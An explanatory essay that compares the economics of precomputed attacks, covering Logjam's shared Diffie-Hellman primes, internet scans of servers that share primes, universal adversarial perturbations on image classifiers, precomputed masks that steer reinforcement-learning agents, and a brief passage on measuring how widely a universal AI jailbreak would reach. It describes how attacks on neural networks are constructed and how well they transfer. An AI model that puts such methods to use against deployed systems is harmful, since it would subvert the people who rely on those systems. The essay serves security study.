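
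A small example shows the principle. Let p be 1,019 and g be 2, and write log n for the exponent that turns 2 into n, modulo 1,019. Exponents repeat after 1,018, so the attacker can drop multiples of 1,018. The attacker computes powers of 2 and keeps those whose remainders are smooth:

| Power | Remainder modulo 1,019 | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 5 | log 5 = 10 |
| 2⁴¹ | 231 = 3 × 7 × 11 | log 3 + log 7 + log 11 = 41 |
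| 2⁷¹ | 343 = 7³ | 3 log 7 = 71 |
| 2¹⁰¹ | 77 = 7 × 11 | log 7 + log 11 = 101 |

Solving these equations gives log 7 = 363, because 3 × 363 is 1,089, which is 71 more than 1,018. It follows that log 11 = 756 and log 3 = 958. The attacker has not needed a target so far.

Suppose Alice now sends 463, a prime that is not in the list. Multiplying it by 2⁴ gives the remainder 275, which is 5² × 11, so her secret exponent is 2 × 10 + 756 − 4 = 772. If Bob sends 421, multiplying by 2⁵ gives 225, or 3² × 5², and his exponent is 2 × 958 + 2 × 10 − 5 = 1,931, which reduces to 913. Each target takes only a few multiplications once the attacker has the list.

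With a 512-bit prime, a random remainder almost never factors into small primes, so the attacker needs a better source of equations. The number field sieve is such a source, and it has four stages.

The attacker begins with **polynomial selection**, choosing two polynomials that have a common root modulo p. Any pair of whole numbers then produces one integer from each polynomial, and these integers are much smaller than p, so they are more likely to be smooth. This stage takes little of the total time, but a good choice of polynomials makes the later stages faster.

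In **sieving**, computers test enormous numbers of pairs and keep those for which both integers are smooth. Each pair kept gives a relation, which is an equation between logarithms. Separate machines can work on separate ranges, so the attacker can use idle computers almost anywhere.

**Linear algebra** means solving the equations together. The computers have to exchange data constantly, so adding machines helps less. This stage is also much harder for a discrete logarithm than for factoring a number of the same size, because it requires arithmetic modulo a number almost as long as p, while the matrix entries in factoring are only 0 or 1. The stage produces a database of known logarithms.

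Only the last stage, **descent**, uses the individual target. The attacker first expresses the target in terms of medium-sized primes, then sieves again to express each of those in smaller ones, until the database has the logarithm of every remaining prime. The attacker then adds up these logarithms to get the exponent.

According to Adrian and colleagues, early papers on the number field sieve reported that descent would take as much work as the precomputation, which may have misled people about the risk of sharing a prime. In *Improvements to the general number field sieve for discrete logarithms*, Joux and Lercier (2003) found a way to compute individual logarithms without solving a very large system of equations for each one. A mathematical advance can therefore make a shared component more dangerous by lowering q, even if P stays the same.

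### The cost of one 512-bit prime

Adrian and colleagues adapted CADO-NFS, a freely available implementation of the sieve, and ran it on three 512-bit primes that servers were using. Each prime took slightly over a week and about the same amount of computation. Below, a core-hour means one processor core working for one hour.

| Stage | Core-hours | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 7,600 | 3 hours |
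| Sieving | 21,400 | 15 hours |
| Linear algebra | 60,000 | 120 hours |

The one-time work P was therefore 89,000 core-hours, or about ten core-years. Sieving used 2,000 to 3,000 cores at a time and produced 40 million relations, of which 28 million were distinct. The team deliberately sieved more than it had to, because the extra relations gave a smaller matrix, with about 2.2 million rows, and a larger database, which made the descent for each target faster.

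The database for each prime took up 2.5 gigabytes. With it, the team computed 3,500 individual logarithms on a 36-core machine in a median of 70 seconds each, with times ranging from 34 to 206 seconds. Adrian and colleagues listed the work as about 10 core-minutes per logarithm, so an attacker could break more than 500,000 key exchanges before the computation spent on them equaled the precomputation.

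Precomputation for the number field sieve breaks even after fewer targets than a rainbow table does. Building a rainbow table takes more work than searching for one password, so the attacker needs several targets to make up the difference. With the number field sieve, an attack on a single logarithm goes through the same four stages, so c is roughly P + q and the break-even number is about one. An attacker who wanted only one logarithm could reduce the work by leaving out the extra sieving, and compared with that attack, the precomputation would break even at the second target.

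RSA is another widely used method of public-key cryptography. To break an RSA key, the attacker factors a large number that normally belongs to one server. Adrian and colleagues estimated that factoring a 512-bit number took about 0.8 core-years, compared with ten core-years for a Diffie-Hellman prime. But factoring one RSA number does not help with the next, so after 13 targets the attacker would have used more computation on RSA than on a shared prime.

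In their 2019 update, Adrian and colleagues reported that newer software solved the same equations in 9,000 core-hours instead of 60,000 and sieved 20% faster. Together these changes reduce the precomputation, P, to about 34,000 core-hours, with no change to the prime or the underlying method. With newer hardware as well, the precomputation took about two days.

### Why Logjam also needed a flaw in TLS

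The precomputation alone did not let an attacker read traffic from modern browsers. US export rules in the 1990s had restricted strong cryptography, so TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, included an "export-grade" form of Diffie-Hellman with primes of at most 512 bits. Some servers still accepted it in 2015, but browsers no longer offered it. Most ordinary Diffie-Hellman connections used 1024-bit primes, and a database for a 512-bit prime was useless against those.

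Logjam could move those connections to the weaker prime. At the start of a TLS connection, the browser sent a list of cipher suites, which are combinations of cryptographic methods, and the server chose one. If the server chose Diffie-Hellman, it sent p, g and gᵇ with a digital signature. The signature also covered two random values that the browser and server had just exchanged, which stopped an attacker from reusing an old message. But it did not cover the choice of cipher suite, and the signed message had the same form for ordinary and export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

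An attacker who could intercept and change the traffic could therefore alter the browser's request to ask for export-grade Diffie-Hellman, then alter the server's reply to indicate the ordinary kind. The browser received a validly signed message containing a 512-bit prime. Most popular browsers accepted primes that short and continued the connection. The flaw was in the design of the protocol, which the browsers had followed correctly.

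As one more check, each side in TLS ends the exchange by sending a code computed from the shared secret and all the messages it has seen. After the attacker's changes, the browser and server have seen different messages, so their codes do not match. The attacker must forge the server's code before the browser gives up waiting. This requires the shared secret, and hence the logarithm of gᵇ.

This deadline made precomputation necessary even for a single target. Most servers chose a new b for every connection, so an attack that took a week would have finished too late. Even 70 seconds was often too long. Adrian and colleagues could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely, but the other browsers they tested closed the connection after a minute. Command-line programs, which often run unattended, waited much longer or had no time limit.

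An attacker could sometimes avoid the deadline. Some browsers sent their first request before the final check, so an attacker could record it and decrypt it later. Such a request often contains a password or a cookie that identifies the user. If a server reused b, the attacker could also compute the logarithm during one connection and use it in another. Reuse was common with ordinary Diffie-Hellman, but only 0.1% of the export-grade servers in the team's sample reused b.

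The researchers implemented Logjam by building a working interceptor for servers with the most common 512-bit prime. The downgrade increased n in the cost formula by giving the attacker targets that would otherwise have used a different prime.

Some servers were vulnerable without any downgrade because they used 512-bit primes even for ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The FBI's website was one of them until April 2015, using a default prime from the OpenSSL library. Adrian and colleagues did the precomputation for this prime, their third, and then decrypted recordings of their own test connections to the site without changing any traffic.

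A prime that few other servers use protects against shared precomputation, but the server can still be vulnerable if the prime was poorly generated. Cryptographers recommend "safe" primes, for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. Of about 70,000 distinct primes in the team's scans, 4,800 were not safe primes. If p − 1 has enough small factors, an attacker can sometimes recover the secret exponent in pieces, one for each factor, without the number field sieve. The team recovered the complete secret exponents of 159 servers this way, all with 512-bit primes.

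### Estimates and records for larger primes

Adrian and colleagues also estimated the cost of the same attack on primes of 768 and 1024 bits. They timed the first phase of descent at both sizes, which took about 1 core-day for a 768-bit target and 22 core-days for a 1024-bit one. They estimated the rest from their own experiments, from earlier records that included the factoring of a 768-bit number, and from the theoretical running time of the sieve, which grows roughly as

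exp(1.923 (ln p)^(1/3) (ln ln p)^(2/3))

A year later, another group finished a 768-bit computation. *Computation of a 768-bit prime field discrete logarithm*, by Kleinjung, Diem and colleagues, reported a total of about 5,300 core-years, a seventh of the 2015 estimate. The table compares the figures, although core-years on different processors are not exactly equivalent.

| Prime | Sieving (core-years) | Linear algebra (core-years) | Whole precomputation (core-years) | Each target |
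|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 bits, 2015 estimate | 8,000 | 28,500 | 36,500 | 2 core-days |
| 768 bits, 2016 computation | 4,000 | 920 | 5,300 | 43 core-hours |
| 1024 bits, 2015 estimate | 10 million | 35 million | 45 million | 30 core-days |
| 1024 bits, 2019 estimate | 5 million | 1.1 million | 6 million | 30 core-days |

Most of the error was in the linear algebra. The 2015 estimate assumed a matrix with 150 million rows, but Kleinjung and colleagues needed only 23.5 million. Since the work grows roughly with the square of the number of rows, the smaller matrix should take about a fortieth of the time, which is close to the saving they achieved. They chose polynomials by a method that works for discrete logarithms but not for factoring, and accepted only relations among relatively small primes. The estimate of the work for each target was nearly right. With improved software, each additional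 logarithm took 43 core-hours on average, about a millionth of the time spent on precomputation.

Kleinjung and colleagues attacked a 768-bit prime that nobody used for security. They chose the first suitable prime above a number derived from π so that nobody could suspect them of picking an easy case. In small trials, ten other 768-bit primes yielded relations at rates within about 6% of the same figure. The computing effort for their attack is therefore a fair guide to the effort needed for a 768-bit prime in actual use.

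The lower figure for 768 bits also undermined the 2015 estimate for 1024 bits, which was the earlier 768-bit estimate multiplied by 1,220, the ratio that the formula gives. Kleinjung and colleagues said the 1024-bit estimate should be redone. Adrian and colleagues redid it in 2019, starting from the measured 768-bit figure, and got about 6 million core-years. They warned that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten.

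They also lowered their cost estimate for special-purpose hardware able to process one 1024-bit prime a year, from hundreds of millions of dollars in 2015 to about $13 million by 2019. The lower figure depends on the optimistic assumption that custom chips would make the linear algebra 80 times cheaper, as an earlier study had suggested for factoring. Kleinjung and colleagues were less worried about attacks by academics, and saw no reason to expect a published 1024-bit record within about five years.

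Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether a government has already carried out such a precomputation. Adrian and colleagues argued that leaked documents about the US National Security Agency (NSA) were consistent with one. The documents describe a system for decrypting virtual private network (VPN) traffic. The system needs both sides of the key exchange and any secret the parties had agreed beforehand, and an attack based on discrete logarithms would need the same inputs. This evidence is circumstantial, and the researchers accepted that the agency might have used other methods.

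The computation needed for each target is a problem for their hypothesis. According to the documents, the NSA aimed to recover 100,000 keys an hour. If each key required its own logarithm, and each logarithm took 30 core-days, the agency would have needed 72 million cores running continuously. The hypothesis works only if the agency had a much faster descent, could obtain many keys from one logarithm, or used another method for most of them. Adrian and colleagues thought custom sieving chips could probably also speed up descent.

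The largest published discrete logarithm for an ordinary prime still appears to be a 795-bit computation from December 2019. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports it along with the factoring of a number of the same length. The logarithm took about 3,100 core-years. By the formula, the extra 27 bits should have more than doubled the work of the 768-bit record, but better algorithms and parameters brought the total below that of the earlier record. In a separate paper, *On Improving Integer Factorization and Discrete Logarithm Computation using Partial Triangulation*, Boudot put the work of repeating the 768-bit computation at about 1,260 core-years, less than a twenty-eighth of the 2015 estimate.

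A prime can also be weaker than others of the same length. In 2016 Joshua Fried and three colleagues computed a discrete logarithm for a 1024-bit prime they had constructed to suit a faster version of the sieve. Such a structure can be very hard to detect from the prime alone, so whoever supplies a shared prime could know of a faster precomputation than anyone else does. This is a reason to check how a standard prime was chosen.

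More recent records are for factoring. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, using the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, this took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000, and AI coding agents helped write and tune the software. Lu estimated that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher factored the 896-bit RSA-896 sixteen days later, using the company's Claude model and idle GPUs.

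Some of these savings in factoring should carry over to building a database for a Diffie-Hellman prime, because the sieving stages are similar. Savings in the linear algebra are less certain, because discrete logarithms require arithmetic modulo a very large number, while factoring requires it only modulo 2. Scaling Lu's cost by the running-time formula gives roughly $30 million for factoring a 1024-bit number on GPUs. The precomputation for a 1024-bit prime would probably cost more, and the extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

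## Internet scans: how many servers one computation reached

An attacker's gain from the precomputation for a 512-bit prime is proportional to the number of servers that use that prime, which is the n in the cost formula. No theory predicts n, because it depends on how thousands of administrators set up their machines. In spring 2015 Adrian and colleagues measured it by connecting to servers across the internet and recording how each one responded. This worked because a web server that uses Diffie-Hellman sends its prime unencrypted to anyone who connects.

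### What the scanners offered

The team used ZMap, a program that contacts large numbers of internet addresses and records the replies. In March 2015 they scanned every public IPv4 address for HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and separately scanned the million most popular domains on the company Alexa's list. They found 539,000 HTTPS sites among the popular domains and 14.3 million HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates across the whole address space.

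When the scanner offered Diffie-Hellman, 68.3% of the popular sites accepted the ordinary version and 8.4% accepted the export-grade version. Browsers also offer other methods, which many servers prefer. To estimate how many real connections would use Diffie-Hellman, the team also scanned with the cipher suites that Chrome, Firefox and Safari offered.

The team scanned random samples of 1% of all addresses for VPNs and for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The VPN scan covered both versions of Internet Key Exchange (IKE), which sets up the keys for a common type of VPN. The team offered each server a single prime to test whether the server supported it, then several primes, with the weakest last, to find which one the server preferred. In SSH the client's order of preference determines the choice, so the scanner imitated the latest version of OpenSSH, a standard client.

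A 1% sample is large enough to estimate a large share precisely. The published totals imply about 25,600 usable replies from IKEv1 servers, so a share of 66% has a sampling error of roughly 0.6 percentage points either way. The sample is much less useful for finding rare primes. If 100 servers use a certain prime, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the sample. A larger sample would not help if servers respond differently to a scanner than to their real users, and whether they do became the main dispute about the VPN figures.

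### Two primes and 463 others

Two 512-bit primes covered 92.3% of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, with 82% using one and 10% using the other. The remaining sites used 463 other primes, an average of seven to eight sites per prime. Among all popular sites that supported Diffie-Hellman, 84% used a prime of 1024 bits or fewer, and 94% of those sites used one of five primes.

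Most administrators probably never chose a prime. The most common one was built into the Apache web server from version 2.1.5, released in 2005, until version 2.4.7 disabled export-grade cryptography. The second most common was the default in mod_ssl, an Apache add-on for encrypted connections, from 1999. Other shared primes came from published standards, such as the 1998 Oakley groups, which include fixed primes of 768, 1024 and 1536 bits. Developers built them into VPN software, SSH and the anonymity network Tor.

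Adrian and colleagues saw no apparent disadvantage in sharing a prime if it is long enough. Sharing becomes dangerous when the precomputation is barely feasible, because an attacker who would never do that much computation to attack one server might do it to attack half a million.

### The cost per server

About 564,000 servers with browser-trusted certificates used the Apache prime. If an attacker spreads the 89,000 core-hours of precomputation over all of them, the share of each is

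89,000 × 60/564,000 ≈ 9.5 core-minutes

The descent adds about 10 core-minutes for each logarithm. Breaking one key exchange on every server would therefore take an average of 19.5 core-minutes per server.

If each server had its own 512-bit prime, the attacker would have to repeat the full 89,000 core-hour computation for each. The total would be about 50 billion core-hours, or 5.7 million core-years, about 270,000 times as much. This is close to the 2019 estimate for a single 1024-bit prime. But separate primes would protect these servers only against an attacker who wants to break them all. An attacker targeting one server would still need only ten core-years, just as a salt does not slow the search for one password.

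The precomputation per server rises quickly for less common primes. The mod_ssl prime's precomputation takes about 89,000 core-hours, and about 89,000 servers used that prime, so the work comes to about one core-hour per server. Each of the 463 rarer primes was used by only seven or eight popular sites, so the same work comes to about 12,000 core-hours per site.

The figure of 9.5 core-minutes depends on which servers count as targets. Adrian and colleagues estimated that an attacker with databases for all 512-bit primes could compromise typical connections to 489,000 trusted servers, fewer than the number that used the Apache prime alone. Applying the Apache prime's share to that total raises the figure to 13 to 14 core-minutes. But a server that changes its secret exponent for every connection can provide thousands of targets, which lowers the figure.

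### What a 1024-bit computation would reach

Nobody has published a precomputation for an ordinary 1024-bit prime, so the number of servers it would expose is a projection. The table gives the share of servers whose typical connections an eavesdropper could have decrypted in 2015 without altering any traffic.

| Servers | With one 1024-bit prime | With ten 1024-bit primes |
|---|---|---|
| Popular HTTPS sites | 17.9% | 24.0% |
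| HTTPS servers with trusted certificates | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| VPN servers, IKEv1 | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| VPN servers, IKEv2 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH servers | 25.7% | 25.7% |

An attacker would need two precomputations to achieve all the figures in the middle column. The HTTPS figures are for the most common 1024-bit prime on the web, and the VPN and SSH figures are for the prime in Oakley Group 2.

The number of servers exposed per prime falls steeply after the first. Among popular HTTPS sites, the first prime would expose 98,500, while the next nine together would add 33,500, or about 3,700 each. At six million core-years per prime, the first takes about 61 core-years per site and the others about 1,600.

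Precomputing for nine more primes would not raise the estimate for VPNs. VPN servers choose from a short list of standard groups, and Oakley Group 2 was the only 1024-bit group that Adrian and colleagues tested. To reach the remaining servers, an attacker would have to precompute for longer primes, and they estimate that a 2048-bit prime takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one.

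SSH lets a server define its own group, but this reduced the use of shared groups less than it could have. In the scan that imitated OpenSSH, 21.8% of servers chose Oakley Group 2 directly and 37.4% chose a group they had defined themselves. A tenth of these server-defined groups were 1024 bits long, and nearly all of the 1024-bit ones were also Oakley Group 2.

Returns from additional primes fall more slowly for an attacker who can alter traffic to make servers use Diffie-Hellman when they would normally choose something else. Precomputation for one prime would then expose 37.1% of popular HTTPS sites, and for ten primes 56.1%. Mail servers relied less on common primes. Three quarters of the servers for IMAPS, a protocol for reading mail, supported Diffie-Hellman, but the ten most common 1024-bit primes covered only 5.4% of them.

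### Disputes over the figures

Paul Wouters, a core developer of the VPN program Libreswan, disputed the 66% in a 2015 blog post, *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken*. A VPN server has to agree on a prime before it has identified the client. It might accept a 1024-bit prime at first because one old device needs it, then refuse to continue with any other device. A scanner that cannot log in would detect only the acceptance and wrongly count the server as vulnerable.

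Wouters also objected to the denominator. About 80,000 hosts in the sample sent a valid IKE reply, but the team counted only the 44.2% that accepted at least one of the scanner's offers. Some of the others may have refused because their owners had banned 1024-bit primes. The scanner also offered stronger groups, but according to Wouters, a server would still refuse an offer with the wrong cipher or login method.

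Alex Halderman, one of the Logjam researchers, told Threatpost that the team would take more measurements, but that nobody disputed that the problem affected a very large number of VPNs. An unnamed colleague conceded that the scan could not detect whether a server used a stronger exchange in the second phase of the connection. The colleague rejected other points and said a server with both weak and strong settings would probably count as supporting 1024-bit primes but not as preferring them. The 2019 version of the paper kept the 66.1% figure.

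Even if every host the team left out was safe, just under 30% of the hosts that replied would still have chosen Oakley Group 2. That figure does not correct for servers that would have refused later in the connection, which no outside scan can detect.

The HTTPS figures have a different weakness because they count every site equally. A comment under Wouters' post, signed by the cryptographers Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir, described a separate test of the million most popular sites. In that test, 18.7% of successful connections used Diffie-Hellman, with primes of any length. The share fell to 4.5% for the top 1,000 sites and 2% for the top 100. The Logjam scans are consistent with this, since the most popular site that chose either of the two most common 1024-bit primes ranked 31st. One computation could therefore have reached a sixth of popular sites but a much smaller share of web traffic.

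### The inference about the NSA

The scans also support the argument that the NSA had already done such a precomputation. According to the leaked documents, the agency's system sent the captured set-up messages of a VPN connection to high-performance computers and stored the encrypted traffic for up to 15 minutes while it waited for a key. An attacker with a database of logarithms would work much the same way. The scans suggest that one database would have been enough for most VPNs, because most of the servers profiled chose Oakley Group 2 even when the scanner offered something stronger.

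Adrian and colleagues considered the most compelling evidence to be that the NSA's process appeared to work on a wide range of VPNs without anyone having to break into each device. They also compared their $13 million hardware estimate with the 2012 US cryptologic budget of $10.5 billion, which was large enough to cover it.

With 2,880 cores, the agency could have computed the logarithm for a single key within the 15-minute limit, but this does not explain how it could have met its hourly target.

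The documents also mention "implants", hidden programs on VPN devices. Adrian and colleagues argued that these were a separate method, because they allowed traffic to be decrypted without the set-up messages that the main system required. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, was not persuaded. In a message that Wouters quoted in *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015), Gutmann pointed out that every specific successful attack mentioned in the leaked documents involves stolen keys, tampered hardware or something similar. He argued that almost any of these methods would take less effort than breaking 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman.

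Gutmann's objection is strongest for individual targets, where stealing a key is easy. It explains large-scale passive decryption less well, and a shared prime would help most there. The scans suggest that a precomputation would be worthwhile for an agency with that aim, but they provide no evidence that anyone carried one out.

### More recent scans

Later scans have been narrower. Gegenhuber, Holzbauer and colleagues (2024), in what may be the most recent scan to count shared Diffie-Hellman primes, *Diffie-Hellman Picture Show*, tested the gateways that mobile operators run for Wi-Fi calling. Phones use IKE to set up an encrypted connection to these gateways. In late 2023 the team offered each gateway one group at a time. Of the 275 operators that responded, 79% supported Oakley Group 2 and 41% supported the 768-bit group. The mobile industry's standard had prohibited Oakley Group 2 in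 2016 and had never included the 768-bit group.

These figures measure support, so they are comparable to the 86% to 91% of VPN servers that supported Oakley Group 2 in 2015, not the 66% that preferred it. Support still matters because an attacker may be able to force a connection to use the weaker group. When a phone proposed a weak group although both sides supported a stronger one, only 42% of operators asked it to switch.

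Gegenhuber and colleagues also found 13 operators, with an estimated 140 million subscribers in total, whose gateways all used the same ten private keys. All 13 had bought their core network from the same manufacturer. These operators shared the secret exponents as well as the primes, so anyone who obtained the ten keys could decrypt connections without computing a logarithm, which would reduce the per-target work q to almost nothing.

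Diffie-Hellman with ordinary primes has become rare on the web in the newest version of TLS. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) recorded about 64,500 successful connections to web, mail and other servers. Only two used a standard prime, which was 3072 bits long. The elliptic curve X25519 accounted for 49% of all connections and 87% of those that used TLS 1.3. Servers share parameters as much as ever, but now they mostly share a curve with no known practical precomputation attack.

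The other 43% of servers did not support TLS 1.3, and the published counts do not break them down by prime. Aviram's *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*, a recent internet standard, reports that many TLS 1.2 servers now generate their own primes, following advice given after Logjam. This makes a single precomputation less useful, but a browser has no practical way to check that an unfamiliar prime is sound. The standard forbids all finite-field Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.2.

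### What a census of AI models would have to count

The corresponding number for a universal jailbreak is how many deployed AI products run on the same base model, the general-purpose model that a company adapts for its product. Counting these products would be harder than counting servers that share a prime. A chatbot does not have to identify its model, and its answer may be wrong if asked. The company can also switch models without telling users, or send different requests to different models.

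Both disputes about the 2015 scans would arise again in a census of products. A product might accept a test message from an anonymous visitor but apply stricter filters elsewhere, much as a VPN server can accept a weak prime and then refuse the connection. A list of products would give a little-used website the same weight as a chatbot with millions of users, so the census would need to count requests as well as products. Even a complete census would give n but not the success rate s.

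## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers: one perturbation, many images

In work presented in 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined universal perturbations exactly. They measured the success rate s for six image classifiers by adding one perturbation to thousands of images and counting the labels that changed.

They treated an image as a list x of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a perturbation as a list v of the same length. If k(x) is the label that a classifier gives to x, then v is universal when

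‖v‖ ≤ ξ

and, for an image x picked at random from natural images,

Pr(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The number ξ limits the size of the perturbation, and 1 − δ is the lowest acceptable fooling rate. If δ is 0.2, v must change the labels of at least 80% of images. Any change of label counts, even from a wrong label to the right one.

The team measured the pattern's size in two ways. Under the maximum norm, ‖v‖ is the largest change to any single colour value. They capped this at 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which makes the pattern hard to see. In other tests they used the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a limit of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for an average image.

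### Computing the perturbation

The attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the attacker moves on. Otherwise, the attacker adds to v the smallest further perturbation that would change the label.

These additions would soon make v too large, so after each one the attacker projects v back to the allowed size, replacing it with the nearest list of changes that satisfies the limit. Under the maximum norm, every change above 10 becomes 10 and every change below −10 becomes −10.

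Adjusting the perturbation for one image can stop it from working on another, so the attacker makes several passes through the set and stops when the fooling rate on the set reaches the target. The final perturbation is within the size limit but not necessarily the smallest possible. Taking the images in a different order gives a different perturbation. Five perturbations the team computed for one network were almost at right angles to one another, so a filter that detected one might miss the rest.

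### Results on six networks

The six networks were well-known designs of the time that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each network from 10,000 images, about ten per category, and tested it on 50,000 others. Under the maximum-norm limit, fooling rates on the test images ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. Each rate was within two percentage points of the rate on the 10,000 images used to compute the perturbation, so the perturbations worked about as well on new images.

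The attacker does not need many images. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, made GoogLeNet misclassify more than 30% of the test images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes some later methods that use no images at all and work from the network's internal responses.

The team also tested each perturbation on the other five networks. Each row of the table is a perturbation made for one network, and each column is a network the team tested it on.

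| Made for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
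| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

When a perturbation computed for one network was tested on another, the fooling rates ranged from 39.2% to 74.0% and averaged 52%. The rates were highest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in their number of layers. The rate for a pair of networks also depended on which one the perturbation was computed for. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, while the ResNet-152 perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 47.0%.

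If an attacker faced all six networks equally often, the VGG-16 perturbation alone would succeed on 65% of images. Computing a separate perturbation for each network would raise this to 84% but require roughly six times the one-time work. An attacker facing six Diffie-Hellman primes would need a separate precomputation for each, because the work done for one prime doesn't help against another.

### What the attacker saves

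A direct attack on one image means solving one boundary-crossing problem, which takes work c. A pass through 10,000 training images means solving up to 10,000 of them, so P is up to 10,000c per pass. The per-target work q is a single addition, close to nothing. If direct attacks always succeed, an attacker who needs one pass for VGG-19 breaks even at

P/(sc − q) ≈ 10,000/0.778 ≈ 12,900 images

and one who needs five passes breaks even at about 64,000. These are upper estimates, since the attacker skips any image that v already fools. With 500 training images and a 30% fooling rate, the figure is about 1,700 images per pass.

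Oechslin's rainbow table, by comparison, took less total computation than direct attacks by the sixth password. A universal perturbation must be used on far more images before it saves computation, because attacking one image directly takes so little. Finding one password directly means searching billions of keys, while someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate how to alter one image in moments.

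The larger gain is that the attacker needs less during the attack. A direct attack requires the image in advance, a copy of the classifier or many queries to it, and time to compute, while an attacker who already has a universal perturbation needs none of these.

### Precomputed masks against agents

An attacker has the least time when the target is an agent acting on a stream of images. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and uses a neural network to choose each action from what it observes. An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, which leaves the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame.

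*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares the computing time of universal perturbations with that of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes a new perturbation in a single step for each state, which is the input the network receives before each decision. The paper's measurements give P, q and c in seconds, which is enough to calculate the break-even point. DQN, PPO and A2C are methods of training an agent.

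| Agent | Precomputation (P) | Per state, precomputed (q) | Per state, FGSM (c) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | 1.3 ms | 28,600 states |
| Pong, PPO | 41.9 s | 0.027 ms | 2.1 ms | 20,200 states |
| Pong, A2C | 11.4 s | 0.027 ms | 2.1 ms | 5,500 states |
| Simulated walker, PPO | 8.75 s | 0.029 ms | 0.31 ms | 31,100 states |
| Simulated humanoid, PPO | 35.9 s | 0.024 ms | 0.35 ms | 110,000 states |

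The last column assumes that both attacks work equally well. They did against the DQN agent playing Pong, where each lowered the agent's average score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. An Atari agent in these tests made 15 decisions a second, so 28,600 states is about half an hour of play. On the humanoid, FGSM was more effective, so the true break-even point is later than the column shows.

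FGSM also met the deadline, so speed alone does not justify the precomputation. However, FGSM requires the attacker to rewrite the agent's memory. The Atari agents combined the last four frames into one state, and FGSM perturbs all four after the last has arrived, when the other three are already in memory. Tekgul and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who could rewrite those frames could ruin the agent's performance without any perturbation. A universal perturbation is ready before the first frame, so the attacker only has to alter frames as they come in.

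Another method, which averages gradients over the opening states of a game, took 5.3 seconds against the same Pong agent. That is hundreds of times longer than the gap between frames, so an attacker who did this work during play would have to freeze the game. When the team did the same work beforehand on a copy of the agent, the attack ran in real time. Logjam's attackers faced a similar time constraint.

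An attacker can also prepare a set of perturbations in advance and choose among them during the attack. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) used 10,000 observations of a game-playing agent to compute one mask for each action in the game. Adding a mask to the current frame makes the agent take the corresponding action, almost regardless of what the frame shows. At each step the attacker chooses an action and looks up its mask, which is about as close as attacks on neural networks come to using a stored table.

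Hussenot and colleagues used the masks to make agents follow the strategy of a different, better-scoring agent. The masks steered more than 99% of actions, and the agents' scores reached those of the better agent's strategy. FGSM, limited to the latest frame, steered at most about 75% of actions on Space Invaders and never matched those scores. Even when weaker masks steered 85% of actions, the agent's score fell short.

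This result conflicts with a survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), which describes universal perturbations as quick to apply but less effective, because the attacker does not fit them to each observation. The difference probably arises because Hussenot and colleagues optimised each mask over many steps, while FGSM takes one. With equal optimisation, a perturbation fitted to the current frame should do at least as well as a mask, but the attacker cannot do that much optimisation for each frame during a game.

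How well one mask works also depends on how similar the targets are. Frames of a game resemble one another far more than photographs do. When Tekgul and colleagues tried their gradient-averaging method on ImageNet photographs, it fooled the VGG-16 network on at most 30% of them, compared with 78% for the 2017 algorithm. CopyCAT's approach did work on photographs. Hussenot and colleagues trained a mask on 80 photographs to produce the label "tiger shark", and it did so on 88% of other test images. They did not state a size limit for that mask, so its success rate cannot be compared directly with the 2017 figures.

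Universal perturbations transfer unevenly between robot controllers. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested them on five kinds that learn by imitating demonstrations. In one task, a perturbation made for a diffusion policy cut that controller's success rate from 99% under random noise to zero. It cut a simpler controller's rate from 72% to 1%, but a third kind, VQ-BeT, still succeeded half the time. A perturbation made for the simpler controller barely affected VQ-BeT, which succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 93% under random noise.

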